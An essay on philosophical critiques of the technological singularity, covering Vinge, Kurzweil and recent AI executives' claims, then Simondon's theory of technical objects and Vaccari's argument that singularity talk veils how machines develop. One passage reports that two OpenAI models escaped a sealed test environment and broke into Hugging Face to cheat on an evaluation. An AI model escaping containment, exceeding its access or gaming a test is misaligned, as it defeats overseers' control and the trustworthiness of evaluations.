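# Philosophical critiques of the technological singularity as a myth that hides how machines develop

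## The singularity as a forecast and as a story

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, above all artificial intelligence, begins to advance so fast that human life changes in ways people cannot now foresee. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have announced that the turning point is close or has already come. Economists and engineers mostly argue about whether such an acceleration will happen. Some philosophers of technology argue instead that the singularity works as a myth. In their view, people who speak of it treat machines as signs of where history is going and lose sight of how people build them. Assessing this criticism requires distinguishing the several meanings that the word "singularity" has had.

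### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes second-hand from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark includes no date or mechanism for this singularity and no reference to thinking machines.

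In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where quantities such as density become infinite. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, traces the metaphor to black holes rather than mathematics. This is doubtful for von Neumann, whose phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of functions, but it fits Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the word popular. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge argued that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, they will reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time inside a black hole.

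Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He wrote that superhuman intelligence could come from computers that "wake up", from large networks that do the same, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological route depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

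The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wider public in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated from curves, using what he calls the law of accelerating returns, to predict human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of humans with computers in about 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates. Other forecasters have had to move theirs. The statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected in 1988 that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would exist before 2010, and ten years later he predicted human-level AI itself for 2040. The period Vinge predicted ends in four years.

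### Three claims under one name

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change comes faster in each era than in the one before. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much as the last few did. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. Kurzweil is the main advocate.

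An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop. Human intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce minds cleverer than human ones, those minds can design still cleverer minds. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then runs at the speed of electronics until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky counts himself in this school, along with Good.

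The *event horizon* takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future with something cleverer in it will differ in kind from anything before. The strong version says that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky attributes this school to Vinge. (The chess example proves less than it seems to. A spectator who cannot guess a single one of Deep Blue's moves can still be confident that it will beat an amateur.)

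The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A forecaster might extend that curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon claim rules this out because it holds that nothing past that arrival can be predicted. The intelligence explosion claim also rules it out, because progress should outpace the old curve once faster minds do the designing. A trend that continued smoothly after superhuman AI would therefore support Kurzweil's theory and count against Good's. Hardly any evidence can support "the singularity" in general, so it has to support one of these claims in particular.

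Eden is more hopeful that "singularity" has a stable meaning, and finds three elements in every careful account: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, meaning a break after which the old measures and models stop working. Even these elements don't fit everyone's view. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but sees one more step in a long cosmic series rather than a break.

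### Hypothesis and narrative

From here on, a *singularity hypothesis* means a forecast, with a stated mechanism, that technological or AI progress will accelerate drastically. A *singularity narrative* is a story that gives technology a single origin, direction and destination, with the singularity as its turning point or its end. The hypothesis is false if the acceleration does not happen. Even if it happens on schedule, the narrative could still be wrong about how technology develops.

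Eden similarly distinguishes singularity hypotheses from the "singularity meme" of films such as *The Terminator*, in which malevolent machines rise against humanity. Under this division, films tell stories and scholars make forecasts, but Vinge's 1993 paper contains some of both.

Much of Vinge's paper is a hypothesis. He proposes a mechanism, in which greater intelligence speeds up progress, including progress in making greater intelligence. He cites a trend in hardware as support and gives a range of dates. He also writes that if he was wrong, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

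Vinge's paper also contains a story, in which the coming change is comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The story begins with human competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology. Because of these, Vinge writes, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Humanity will "slide toward the edge" and notice "symptoms" along the way, among them the automation of higher and higher jobs and the ever quicker spread of radical ideas. The story ends in the "Post-Human era", and the paper closes with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson about God as mind grown past human comprehension.

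The forecast does not depend on any of this, but the story adds a way of interpreting events. Once lost jobs count as signs that the singularity is approaching, every new piece of automation seems to confirm it, even automation unrelated to superhuman intelligence. Vinge is not a simple fatalist. He argues that people are "the initiators" and can set the starting conditions, as a small nudge can start an avalanche one way or another. But this picture still treats the singularity as inevitable and gives people some influence only over how it happens.

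### How the word is used now

An influential recent use of the word is in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. The post makes forecasts that anyone can check. It says that systems that reach novel insights will likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. Altman also points out that researchers already use AI to speed up AI research. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but grants that it differs from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He describes a financial loop as well, in which the value that AI creates pays for more data centres.

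The image of an event horizon conflicts with Altman's forecasts, because nobody can see past an event horizon, yet he goes on to describe the 2030s. He also insists that progress is "one smooth curve", but a smooth exponential curve has no turning point. It doubles in equal intervals of time, so any stretch of it looks like any other once the scale is adjusted. Altman partly acknowledges this when he says that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If so, an observer could not tell from the curve that the singularity had begun.

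A year later, on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but that definition is the reporter's. Altman seems to mean that superintelligent AI, once a distant dream, is now at hand.

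Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other advances (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, *Fortune*), but he did not define the term.

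Sceptics offered their own definitions. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several meanings. If the word means growth beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the systems off, and a human at OpenAI had launched the test. If it means Kurzweil's merger of people with AI through brain interfaces, that has plainly not happened. Both men's replies are fair against the definitions they address, but they are weaker against Altman, who had already written in 2025 that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

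Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "singularity" to mean a period. According to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he and his colleagues had debated beforehand. When asked at Stanford that week what he had meant, he said that the singularity is the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities (McDowell, 2026). He expects AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. The foothills image implies that the destination is already fixed, which fits poorly with his remark to the same Stanford audience that the future "is still to be written".

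Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He defined the singularity as a state in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that humans struggle to keep up (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence of its beginning, and cited AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture in mathematics, its use in designing viruses and drugs, and an almost tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. Clark's hypothesis can be tested. He notes that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, so a lasting reversal would support his view. He also quotes Vinge, borrows the event horizon for the lecture's title,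 and describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

### Three views of technology, and the critique

Philosophers who object to this way of talking rely on a few general positions about technology. *Instrumentalism* is the view that technologies are neutral means to ends that people choose. A car can take its driver to a hospital or to a bank robbery, and the driver is responsible for the choice. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology is the main cause of social change. On this view, the car produced suburbs, commuting and the out-of-town supermarket. *Substantivism* goes further and holds that technology is a force with its own laws, values and direction, largely beyond human control. On this view, the car brought with it a demand for speed and convenience, people rebuilt towns to meet that demand, and now even those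 who dislike driving have to live by it.

The singularity narrative leans towards substantivism, often without argument. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", which attributes the acceleration to the machines alone. The philosopher Andrés Vaccari gave the fullest version of the objection in 2020, drawing on the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon, and others have made similar objections from quite different starting points.

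The objection is that particular people build machines, and that "technology" is not a force that produces them or moves them towards a destination. The builders use parts that other people designed for other purposes, depend on somebody's money, and work within limits set by materials, energy and earlier decisions. Some designs work and many do not. Describing this history as one long climb towards the singularity leaves out what would explain the machines, and makes choices that people could have made differently look inevitable.

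## What a technical object is and how it develops

A critic who says that the singularity narrative hides how machines develop needs an account of how they do develop. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, takes his from Gilbert Simondon. Simondon (1924–1989) taught philosophy for seven years at a lycée in Tours, where he also taught physics, Greek and Latin, according to *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, Crevoisier and Widmaier's (2023) notes for a teachers' course. His *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) was the shorter companion to his main doctoral thesis. Its argument depends on examples such as engines and radio valves, which it discusses unusually often for a work of philosophy.

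Simondon begins by objecting to the way people classify machines by use. They call a steam engine, a petrol engine and a clock spring "engines", although a spring works more like a crossbow than like a steam engine. To understand a machine technically, he argues, we have to look at how it works and at the line of designs it came from. A *technical object* is a tool, machine or component considered in that way. The petrol engine, for example, is a continuing succession of designs. An engine of 1956 is a later stage than one of 1910 because its parts depend on one another much more closely, not because it is better for every purpose. The older engine tolerates overheating better, and fishermen went on using old car engines in their boats.

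### From abstract to concrete

In an *abstract* technical object, each part has one function, and the designer treats its other effects as problems to limit. In a *concrete* object, parts serve several functions at once and support one another, so that some of the effects that were problems now help the whole to work. *Concretization* is the process by which an abstract design becomes a concrete one. Simondon calls an engine abstract, even though it is a physical machine, when it resembles a classroom diagram built in metal, with each part doing its own job in turn. Concretization is a matter of degree, and hardly any object completes it, because engineers never know every physical effect at work in what they build.

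The book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*, uses an air-cooled engine as an example. Burning gas heats the cylinder head, the cap that closes the top of the cylinder, and presses outward on it. Early designers made a head that could hold the pressure, then added metal fins to the outside to shed heat into the passing air. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs that keep the head from bending. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of the same stiffness, so it uses less metal and heat passes through it more easily. The fins therefore improve cooling both by adding surface area and by allowing a thinner wall. Without them, the gas pressure would push the head out of shape.

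Simondon regards this as a convergence of functions rather than a compromise between them, but he admits that the functions do not fully converge. The rib position that gives the most stiffness is not quite the one that lets air flow fastest between the ribs, so the designer still has to give something up. Simondon measures the progress of a technical object by how far successive designs reduce this remaining divergence.

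His longest example is the electron tube, the glass valve that amplified signals in radios before the transistor. The simplest kind, the diode, contains a heated electrode that gives off electrons and a cold one, the anode, that collects them, so current flows in only one direction. Lee de Forest's triode added a wire grid between the two. The triode amplifies because a small change in the grid's voltage produces a large change in the current. But the grid and the anode also form a capacitor, through which part of the output leaks back to the input. If the designer makes the grid and anode much larger, the tube begins to oscillate by itself. Engineers at first cancelled the leak with extra circuitry outside the tube.

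Later they put a second grid, the screen, between the control grid and the anode to block the leak. Because the screen stood in the path of the electrons, it also affected their flow. At the wrong voltage, it stopped them or collected them itself. At a voltage between those of the control grid and the anode, it let them through and also accelerated them, which nobody had planned. Amplification rose to about 200, several times what a triode could give.

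In this new tube, the tetrode, electrons that struck the anode knocked others loose, and these flew back to the screen. To fix this, the engineer Bernard Tellegen added a third, wide-meshed grid, creating the pentode. The grid lets the fast electrons through to the anode and turns the stray ones back. Other designers got the same effect without a third grid by lining up the wires of the screen with those of the control grid, so that the electrons travel in beams. Simondon ranks this beam tetrode as more concrete than the pentode because it is stable without an added part.

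According to Simondon, designers separate functions that interfere with each other and group together those that help each other. Development can therefore divide functions among more parts as well as combine them in fewer. The pentode, for example, has three grids where the triode had one. In the triode, the anode both attracted the electrons and collected them. When the current through a load rose, the anode's voltage fell, so its attraction weakened when it was needed. In the pentode, the screen attracts the electrons at a fixed voltage and the anode only has to collect them. The number of functions per part is therefore a rough guide to concreteness at best, and the better test is whether the parts still interfere with one another.

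Redesigns of this kind come in leaps. Between them, engineers make minor improvements, such as better alloys or lubrication, which reduce the harm from a conflict in the design without removing it. Simondon's example is the X-ray tube with a rotating target. About 1 per cent of the electrons' energy becomes X-rays and nearly all the rest becomes heat, so manufacturers spin the target to spread the heat. If the spinning stops, the beam melts the target almost at once, so the tube needs safety relays that a tube with a fixed target does not. Simondon grants that the device is useful, but objects that such fixes pile up until they look like continuous progress and make the search for a better principle seem less urgent. Performance can rise smoothly while the underlying designs change in jumps. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring technical history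 from a smooth curve, as he does.

### Surroundings, parts and networks

In *Technical Mentality*, Simondon describes the Guimbal turbine, a hydroelectric unit whose design makes sense only in its setting. Its generator sits inside the dam's water pipe, on the turbine's own shaft. A generator small enough to fit there would burn out if it were cooled by air, but the water carries off heat far better. The generator's small size and its place in the pipe therefore make each other possible. Oil fills the casing, where it insulates the generator, passes heat outward, lubricates the bearings and keeps the water out.

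The water in the pipe is an example of an *associated milieu*, the surroundings that a technical object both needs and shapes. The water drives and cools the machine, and the machine stirs and warms the water. Feenberg (2015), in *Simondon e o construtivismo*, gives two simpler examples. A hydroelectric dam creates the lake it draws water from. In a house designed for solar heating, the direction of the sunlight, which is incidental for most houses, becomes part of the heating system.

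Simondon also distinguishes three levels of technical object. An *element* is a component, such as a spark plug. An *individual* is a machine with its own associated milieu. An *ensemble* is a set of machines that exchange information. Barthélémy (2012), in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, stresses that using many machines together is not enough to make a true ensemble.

Simondon matches each level to a period and a mood. In the eighteenth century, elements improved without disrupting people's habits, and people came to believe in steady, limitless progress. The industrial revolution brought machines that did what a worker with tools had done. People saw these machines as rivals and thought of progress as the conquest of nature. In a passage that Vaccari quotes, Simondon says that mathematicians, rather than craftsmen, then began to think of progress as "cosmic". Vaccari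 finds this picture suspiciously current, and mathematicians did supply much of the early talk of a singularity. Simondon expected ensembles and information theory to bring stability in the twentieth century.

This is the least careful part of the book. He writes that machines, like living things, slow the running down of the universe, but he says little to support the hope that they will also stabilize society. His history of three ages ending in harmony shares some of the features that Vaccari dislikes in the singularity narrative.

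### Automatism and the myth of the robot

Simondon calls automatism "a fairly low degree of technical perfection", because to make a machine run through a fixed cycle unaided, a designer has to sacrifice many of the other things it might do. He thinks automation matters more for economic and social reasons than for technical ones. People who idolize machines, he writes, judge a machine by how automatic it is, which he thinks reverses the correct ranking, and they imagine that all machines will one day join into a single great one.

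A machine's technical level rises with its *margin of indetermination*, the part of its behaviour that the design leaves open for outside information to settle. A music box has practically none, since it plays its tune whatever happens in the room. The calculating machines of the 1950s had a good deal, because programmers could set the circuits of the same machine in many different ways, to extract cube roots or translate a simple text. Barthélémy explains that a perfect automaton would be a contradiction, because it would have no margin at all and yet would have to receive and interpret information.

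Simondon infers that open machines need people among them, as an orchestra needs a conductor who sets the tempo and adjusts it to what the musicians play. His argument does not establish this, because his definition of openness does not require the conductor to be human. A machine that runs unsupervised and responds to a wide range of information is not an automaton in his sense. He considers machines that exchange signals directly, such as one oscillator that keeps another in time, but says that a person still regulates the margin. That was a fair description of the equipment he knew. His ranking is a good reason not to equate technical progress with independence from people, but it does not prove that independent machines will never be built.

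The worship of automatism feeds what he calls the myth of the robot, an imaginary double of a human being that he says is "no more a machine than a statue is a living being". Educated people would not say that a painted figure has a will, yet they readily speak of machines that threaten mankind. They also treat machines as lumps of matter whose only meaning is their use. They deal with the contradiction by insisting that machines must be kept in the service of man. This is a precaution against revolt, which would be pointless if machines were only matter.

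Admirers of machines make the same mistake. Simondon writes that the man who wants to dominate others dreams of a thinking machine, hands his humanity over to it and enjoys its triumphs at second hand. In Vaccari's view, the myth makes the machine seem like a sealed unit with powers of its own. He finds the same habit in everyday statements that "technology" will change how people live.

Simondon criticizes explanations that appeal to a machine's supposed will instead of its design and the people who built it and put it to use. This criticism does not apply to every forecast of an intelligence explosion, because such a forecast need not assume that machines have an inner life. A machine without intentions, such as a faulty boiler, can still be dangerous.

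### Technical culture

Simondon blames the mistake on culture, meaning the shared meanings and values that guide people's dealings with the world. Culture treats works of art as meaningful but machines as merely useful. People who know and value machines then give them the only other status that carries dignity, that of sacred objects, which leads to the idolatry. Simondon thinks the strongest cause of alienation in the modern world is people's failure to understand machines, rather than the machines themselves. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, he says that people who only use a technical object can learn no more from it than from a book that props up furniture.

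His remedy is a *technical culture*, in which schools would teach everyone the basic patterns of cause and regulation, just as they teach the basics of literature. A child would know self-regulation and positive feedback as well as mathematical theorems. The intelligence explosion is a claim about positive feedback, and someone with that schooling would know to ask what feeds back into what, how strongly, and what might damp it.

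### Does this bring back an autonomous technology?

Vaccari associates the idea that technology expands by its own laws above all with Jacques Ellul, and uses Simondon to argue against it. But Simondon himself can sound much like its supporters. In the first chapter he writes that technical objects evolve towards a few types by "internal necessity". He holds that stable designs made the production line possible, not the reverse. In the industrial age, he says, needs mould themselves to the object, which "acquires the power to shape a civilization". *Introduction to Simondon*, a commentary in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes technology's "quasiautonomous form of agency". Feenberg sees determinism in most of Simondon's writing, because Simondon looks for what drives development inside each technology rather than in society.

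Feenberg also reports Barthélémy's defence of Simondon against the charge of determinism. Barthélémy argues that determinism supposes a final goal of history, and that Simondon has none because he studies how particular technologies came about. But this defence depends on a demanding definition, since a determinist in the usual sense need not believe that history has a goal.

Simondon's first chapter contains a better defence. He says that each lineage begins with an act of invention, and he ends the chapter by stating that physical causes could rarely have produced concretization without an aim that living people had thought out and realized. On this reading, internal necessity limits what designers can do and suggests what they might try next. For example, the forces in an arch rule out most ways of stacking the stones, but people still have to decide to build the bridge.

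Technical lineages also leave less room for change as they develop, which Simondon calls saturation. The triode left many relations among its parts undetermined, and each redesign settled more of them, so the finished tube left less to adjust. Saturation suggests a history of many separate lines, each with its own starting point and limits, and does not support the idea of one accelerating force.

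Simondon's essay *Culture and technics* (1965) is harder to defend. He praises works such as the Eiffel Tower, whose builders pushed the techniques of the day to their limit and which only later found a use as an aerial mast. He argues that such great technical acts justify themselves and are the most concrete form of humanity's power to evolve. In his view, anyone who seeks to limit them by cultural norms chooses "wilfully to bring a potential evolution to a halt". Kurzweil also presents technology as a continuation of evolution, but Simondon calls each great technical act a dangerous wager and names no final destination. Even so, the essay offers little support to critics who want technology to answer to human purposes.

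### Technical improvement and economic demand

Simondon also considers economic reasons for technical change. A concrete design saves material, labour and energy, so economic and technical reasons often favour the same design. He claims that the technical reasons predominate, citing as evidence that progress is most active where technical constraints outweigh economic ones, as in aviation and military equipment. In the car industry, fashion and advertising interfere with technical progress. Some manufacturers removed the hand crank for starting the engine, which left drivers wholly dependent on the battery, and presented the change as proof that the car was modern.

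This evidence doesn't separate the two kinds of cause. An air force that will pay almost anything for a lighter engine is still a customer, and its demand gives designers a reason to merge parts. The leak in the triode was an obstacle only because somebody wanted more amplification than the tube could safely give. Simondon also ranks air cooling as more concrete than cooling by a water pump, since an air-cooled engine sheds heat by running, while a pump can fail. Carmakers nevertheless moved to water cooling, and even Porsche gave up air cooling for its 911 in the late 1990s. Simondon could reply that outside demands have distorted the development of the car, but if every case that doesn't fit is explained this way, no evidence could count against the claim that internal causes predominate.

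Feenberg uses the history of photography to make a similar objection. In lectures in 1965–66, Simondon treated the features that fashion adds to objects as parasites on their technical core, and he saw mass-produced cameras as a step backwards. He singled out the Polaroid, which combined taking a picture with developing it, as an advance. But for decades photography developed in a different direction. The single-lens reflex camera, in which the photographer looks through the lens that takes the picture, came to combine manual and automatic settings and to accept both cheap and expensive lenses, so one design served amateurs and professionals. Feenberg concludes that Simondon could not have determined from purely technical reasons which problem mattered most.

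Feenberg dates the single-lens reflex to 1965, which is some decades too late. The earlier date makes Simondon's neglect of it even more surprising. Later developments support Simondon more, however. Digital cameras show the picture at once, and Feenberg concedes that the Polaroid's advance finally became popular with them.

Feenberg combines Simondon with constructivism, which explains technological designs by the social groups that interpret a problem and press for a particular solution. Constructivists set aside what makes a device technical, while Simondon sets aside what people want it for. For Feenberg, a concrete design reconciles the demands of different groups as well as the physical effects of different parts. He finds some support for this in Simondon, who said in the same lectures that invention comes about when the "social filter" lets it through. Mills (2011) takes a similar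 approach in *Concrete Software*, where economic and cultural processes also become concretized in technical development.

The combination can be used politically against the common argument that a cleaner machine must be less efficient, so that environmental rules trade efficiency for ideology. The cylinder head is a counter-example to the general form of that argument, because its designers met a second demand with the same structure and also saved metal. Feenberg's later English version, *Concretizing Simondon and Constructivism* (2017), presents this as an argument that citizens can intervene rationally in decisions about technology.

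The argument's scope is less clear. Designers cannot always find such a solution, and even the fins left some trade-offs. *¿Concretización transindividual?* (2025) reads Feenberg as finding a normative criterion for technical development in concretization, but the concept seems insufficient by itself. A missile can be as concrete as a solar house, so someone still has to decide whose demands designers should try to reconcile.

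### The technologist's view

Mystification means replacing an available explanation of how something works or came about with one that hides its causes. A critic can accuse Simondon himself of this. In his view, a worker bound to one machine by routine cannot understand it, an owner sees only costs and output, and a scientist sees only the application of a law. He gives the task of understanding machines to an "organization engineer", a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines. Such a person might write a history like his own account of the electron tube, which discusses inventors and grids but hardly mentions companies, patents or wages. Éduscol, the French education ministry's website for teachers, summarizes an assumption behind that account, which is that individuals, never groups, invent technical objects. This assumption fits poorly with industries in which large teams design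 each product.

*Introduction to Simondon* finds the same blind spot in his plans for education. Teaching people how a machine works does not give them a say in who builds it. Simondon takes for granted that someone will have the power to carry out his plans, and he trusts political institutions to stay neutral in social conflicts.

Vaccari answers the suspicion that Simondon is a substantivist by following Darío Sandrone, who classes him as a *technical realist*. Technical realists hold that technology is a form of knowledge, made up of actions and objects, that rests on objective scientific principles and is partly independent of how anyone uses it. Sandrone places Karl Marx in the same tradition, along with theorists of machines such as Franz Reuleaux. On this reading, Simondon's point is that a thin cylinder head without ribs will bend whoever owns the factory, not that technology is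 a force with aims of its own. Vaccari adds that Simondon often sees the market as a hindrance because it adds superfluous parts and functions to machines, whereas believers in the singularity treat capitalism as part of the natural course of technical progress.

Realism answers the worry about autonomy, since a fact can be independent of what people want without any machine being independent of people. It gives much less support to the idea of a pure line of development that commerce merely disturbs, and the reflex camera and the water-cooled car are both evidence against that idea. Vaccari relies on the idea when he contrasts the "pure" technical object with the market. But his criticism of the singularity narrative needs only the weaker claim that designers work within physical limits and under the demands of the people who pay for and use their machines, and that a change in either can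 change how a lineage develops.

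## Technophany, or how machines become symbols

Vaccari's criticism of the singularity depends on the term *technophany*, which he took from Simondon's course "Psychosociology of Technicity". Simondon began this course on how people understand machines in Lyon in 1960, two years after his book on technical objects. Technophany is the appearance of technicity in culture through symbol, ritual or display. *Technicity* is what makes something technical. For Simondon, it is a way of relating to the world that objects carry, so a machine has it only in connection with the people and equipment that keep the machine working.

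### The sacred stone and the indicator lamp

Simondon modelled the word *technophany* on *hierophany*, the historian of religions Mircea Eliade's term for the appearance of the sacred in an ordinary thing. Beaubois (2013), in *Design et technophanie*, quotes Eliade's example of a sacred stone. It remains a stone and looks like any other, but to believers it has become supernatural.

Simondon drew on Eliade rather than the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who traced the sacred to the life of the group, though Durkheim might seem a more obvious model for a course on social attitudes. Revello, in *Una tecno-estasi*, explains that Simondon wanted to avoid reducing machines to their social role. A car may show its owner's rank, but Simondon thought its technicity had a meaning of its own, just as Eliade thought sacred things did. He presented the parallel as a hypothesis, and most of the course consists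 of examples.

One of the simplest technophanies is the indicator lamp on a piece of equipment. The lamp shows that current is flowing, but it also gives the machine a kind of presence, which Simondon compares to the gaze of someone listening. He says that a complicated device without a lamp looks dead. Similarly, a car's dashboard displays a few facts about how the car is running, and drivers take these as the image of the whole machine.

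Simondon uses the term *ritualization* for the process by which chosen parts of a machine become images and symbols, giving the machine an accepted place in culture. Instrument makers, for instance, print their names on the dial because people look there. On an aircraft altimeter, a name is no use to the pilot and would distract him, but the firm Jaeger still included its own, printing it in glossy black on matt black so that it showed only when light struck it at a certain angle.

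The comparison with Eliade's stone is limited because a technophany can be accurate or misleading about the machine. A technician can check whether a lit lamp correctly indicates that current is flowing, but nobody can test whether a stone is sacred.

### Hidden workings, visible workings and the halo

Simondon calls objects that display their workings *phanerotechnical* and objects that conceal them *cryptotechnical*. A building crane is phanerotechnical, since anyone can see its lattice and counterweight. Beaubois remarks that people tolerate a crane in the city only during construction. The makers of early sewing machines, by contrast, made them look like handmade furniture so that families would accept them in the house. Simondon's own examples include radios shaped like books and barrels, and an electric heater with a red lamp behind its fan to imitate flames.

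He attributes these disguises to the fact that law, language and religious ritual change more slowly than machines, so in a period of rapid invention new machines seem foreign to the rest of a culture. The reverse was true in Rome after the conquest of Greece, when farming and seafaring were familiar and respectable, and Greek words and arts were new. Cicero apologized for using Greek terms but took long metaphors from the growth of wheat.

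A machine's social meaning can outlast the technical fact behind it. Early car engines with their cylinders in a row needed a long bonnet, so a long bonnet was a fair sign of power. Engineers later got more power from smaller engines, but the large bonnet kept its prestige, and some cars had a small engine under a huge bonnet. Customers also disliked two French cars, the Hotchkiss-Grégoire and the Renault Frégate, because their designers had aimed at real aerodynamics rather than the shape buyers considered aerodynamic.

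Simondon describes this social meaning as a halo around the object, and in March 1960 he published an article on the *halo effect* in technology and its use in advertising. Psychologists use the same phrase for the way one good quality leads people to assume others. A halo can begin with a real merit, as the bonnet's did, or a manufacturer can create one. *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon* (Alioui, 2025) discusses the *closed* object, which is complete on the day of sale and can only deteriorate afterwards. Breaking its seals voids the guarantee. Simondon notes that advertisers can present this closure as perfection and so give the product a "halo of false magic". An *open* object lets its users repair and develop it.

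Even an unsealed product can be hard to understand if a factory has made it in ways that suit machines. A printed circuit is harder to repair than hand-made wiring, and a long weld is harder to undo than a row of screws. According to Alioui, advertisers turn to mythology because makers and users can no longer communicate through the object. When customers cannot work out how a car was made, advertisers tell them it is "intelligent". If this is right, refuting a myth about machines will not be enough to get rid of it, because the difficulty that made the myth useful will remain.

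### Vaccari's veiling argument

Vaccari applies this vocabulary to the singularity in a single sentence. The function of the singularity, he writes, is to produce a technophany, "a ritualistic and symbolic guise that veils the technical object". The guise lets the object into culture but also immobilizes it and prevents its free expression. Vaccari does not set out the steps of this argument. The following premises are a reconstruction and not his own wording:

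1. People can explain a machine by how it works and how its design developed.
2. The singularity narrative presents machines as signs of a coming destination.
3. People who see machines as signs of a destination lose sight of that explanation.
4. People who have lost sight of it treat machines as finished wholes, to be welcomed or feared, and this holds back the machines' development.

If all four are true, the narrative both veils machines and immobilizes them.

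Simondon's engines and radio valves fit premise 1 well. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, fits it less well. Engineers can describe how they designed and trained the model, but they often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. In those cases, a story cannot be hiding the explanation, because nobody has one. The model's development is easier to explain, although companies keep much of it secret for commercial reasons unrelated to myth. Another question is who can do the explaining. *Technikos autonomijos problema Gilbert'o Simondono filosofijoje*, a Lithuanian article, also objects to the privileged place that Simondon gives the technologist, and calls for wider public debate about technical development.

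Vinge's "symptoms" of the approaching singularity and Musk's comment after the Hugging Face break-in are good evidence for premise 2. Musk took the break-in as a sign of the times, though people could explain it as an attempt to cheat on a test. But a person can treat an event as a sign and also investigate its causes.

Premise 3 rules out that combination, and it is the weakest of the four. It is a claim about how people think, but Vaccari offers no survey or experiment to support it. He points to headlines about what "technology" will do, which he says conceal the forces behind the change. Such headlines do leave out the causes, but that doesn't show that readers stop asking about them. Yudkowsky believes in an intelligence explosion and has written at length about the feedback that would drive it. The premise may still hold for people who know of the singularity only from headlines, but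 someone would need to test that.

Simondon's course gives some support to the idea of immobilization in premise 4. He describes collectors in Italy and England who bring an old car into the house, where it stands still as an object of contemplation. The bonnets that stayed large after engines shrank are a less extreme example of prestige interfering with design. AI systems do not obviously fit this pattern, since the companies whose leaders talk about the singularity replace their models every few months.

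Vaccari also says that belief in the singularity is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy that drives technological change. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity immobilizes machines, unless the belief speeds up one line of development at the expense of others. Investors who expect superintelligence, for example, might pay for ever larger general models and neglect small ones that users could inspect and repair. Machines would then lose openness in Simondon's sense. This conjecture is reasonable, but it needs evidence about where the money would otherwise have gone.

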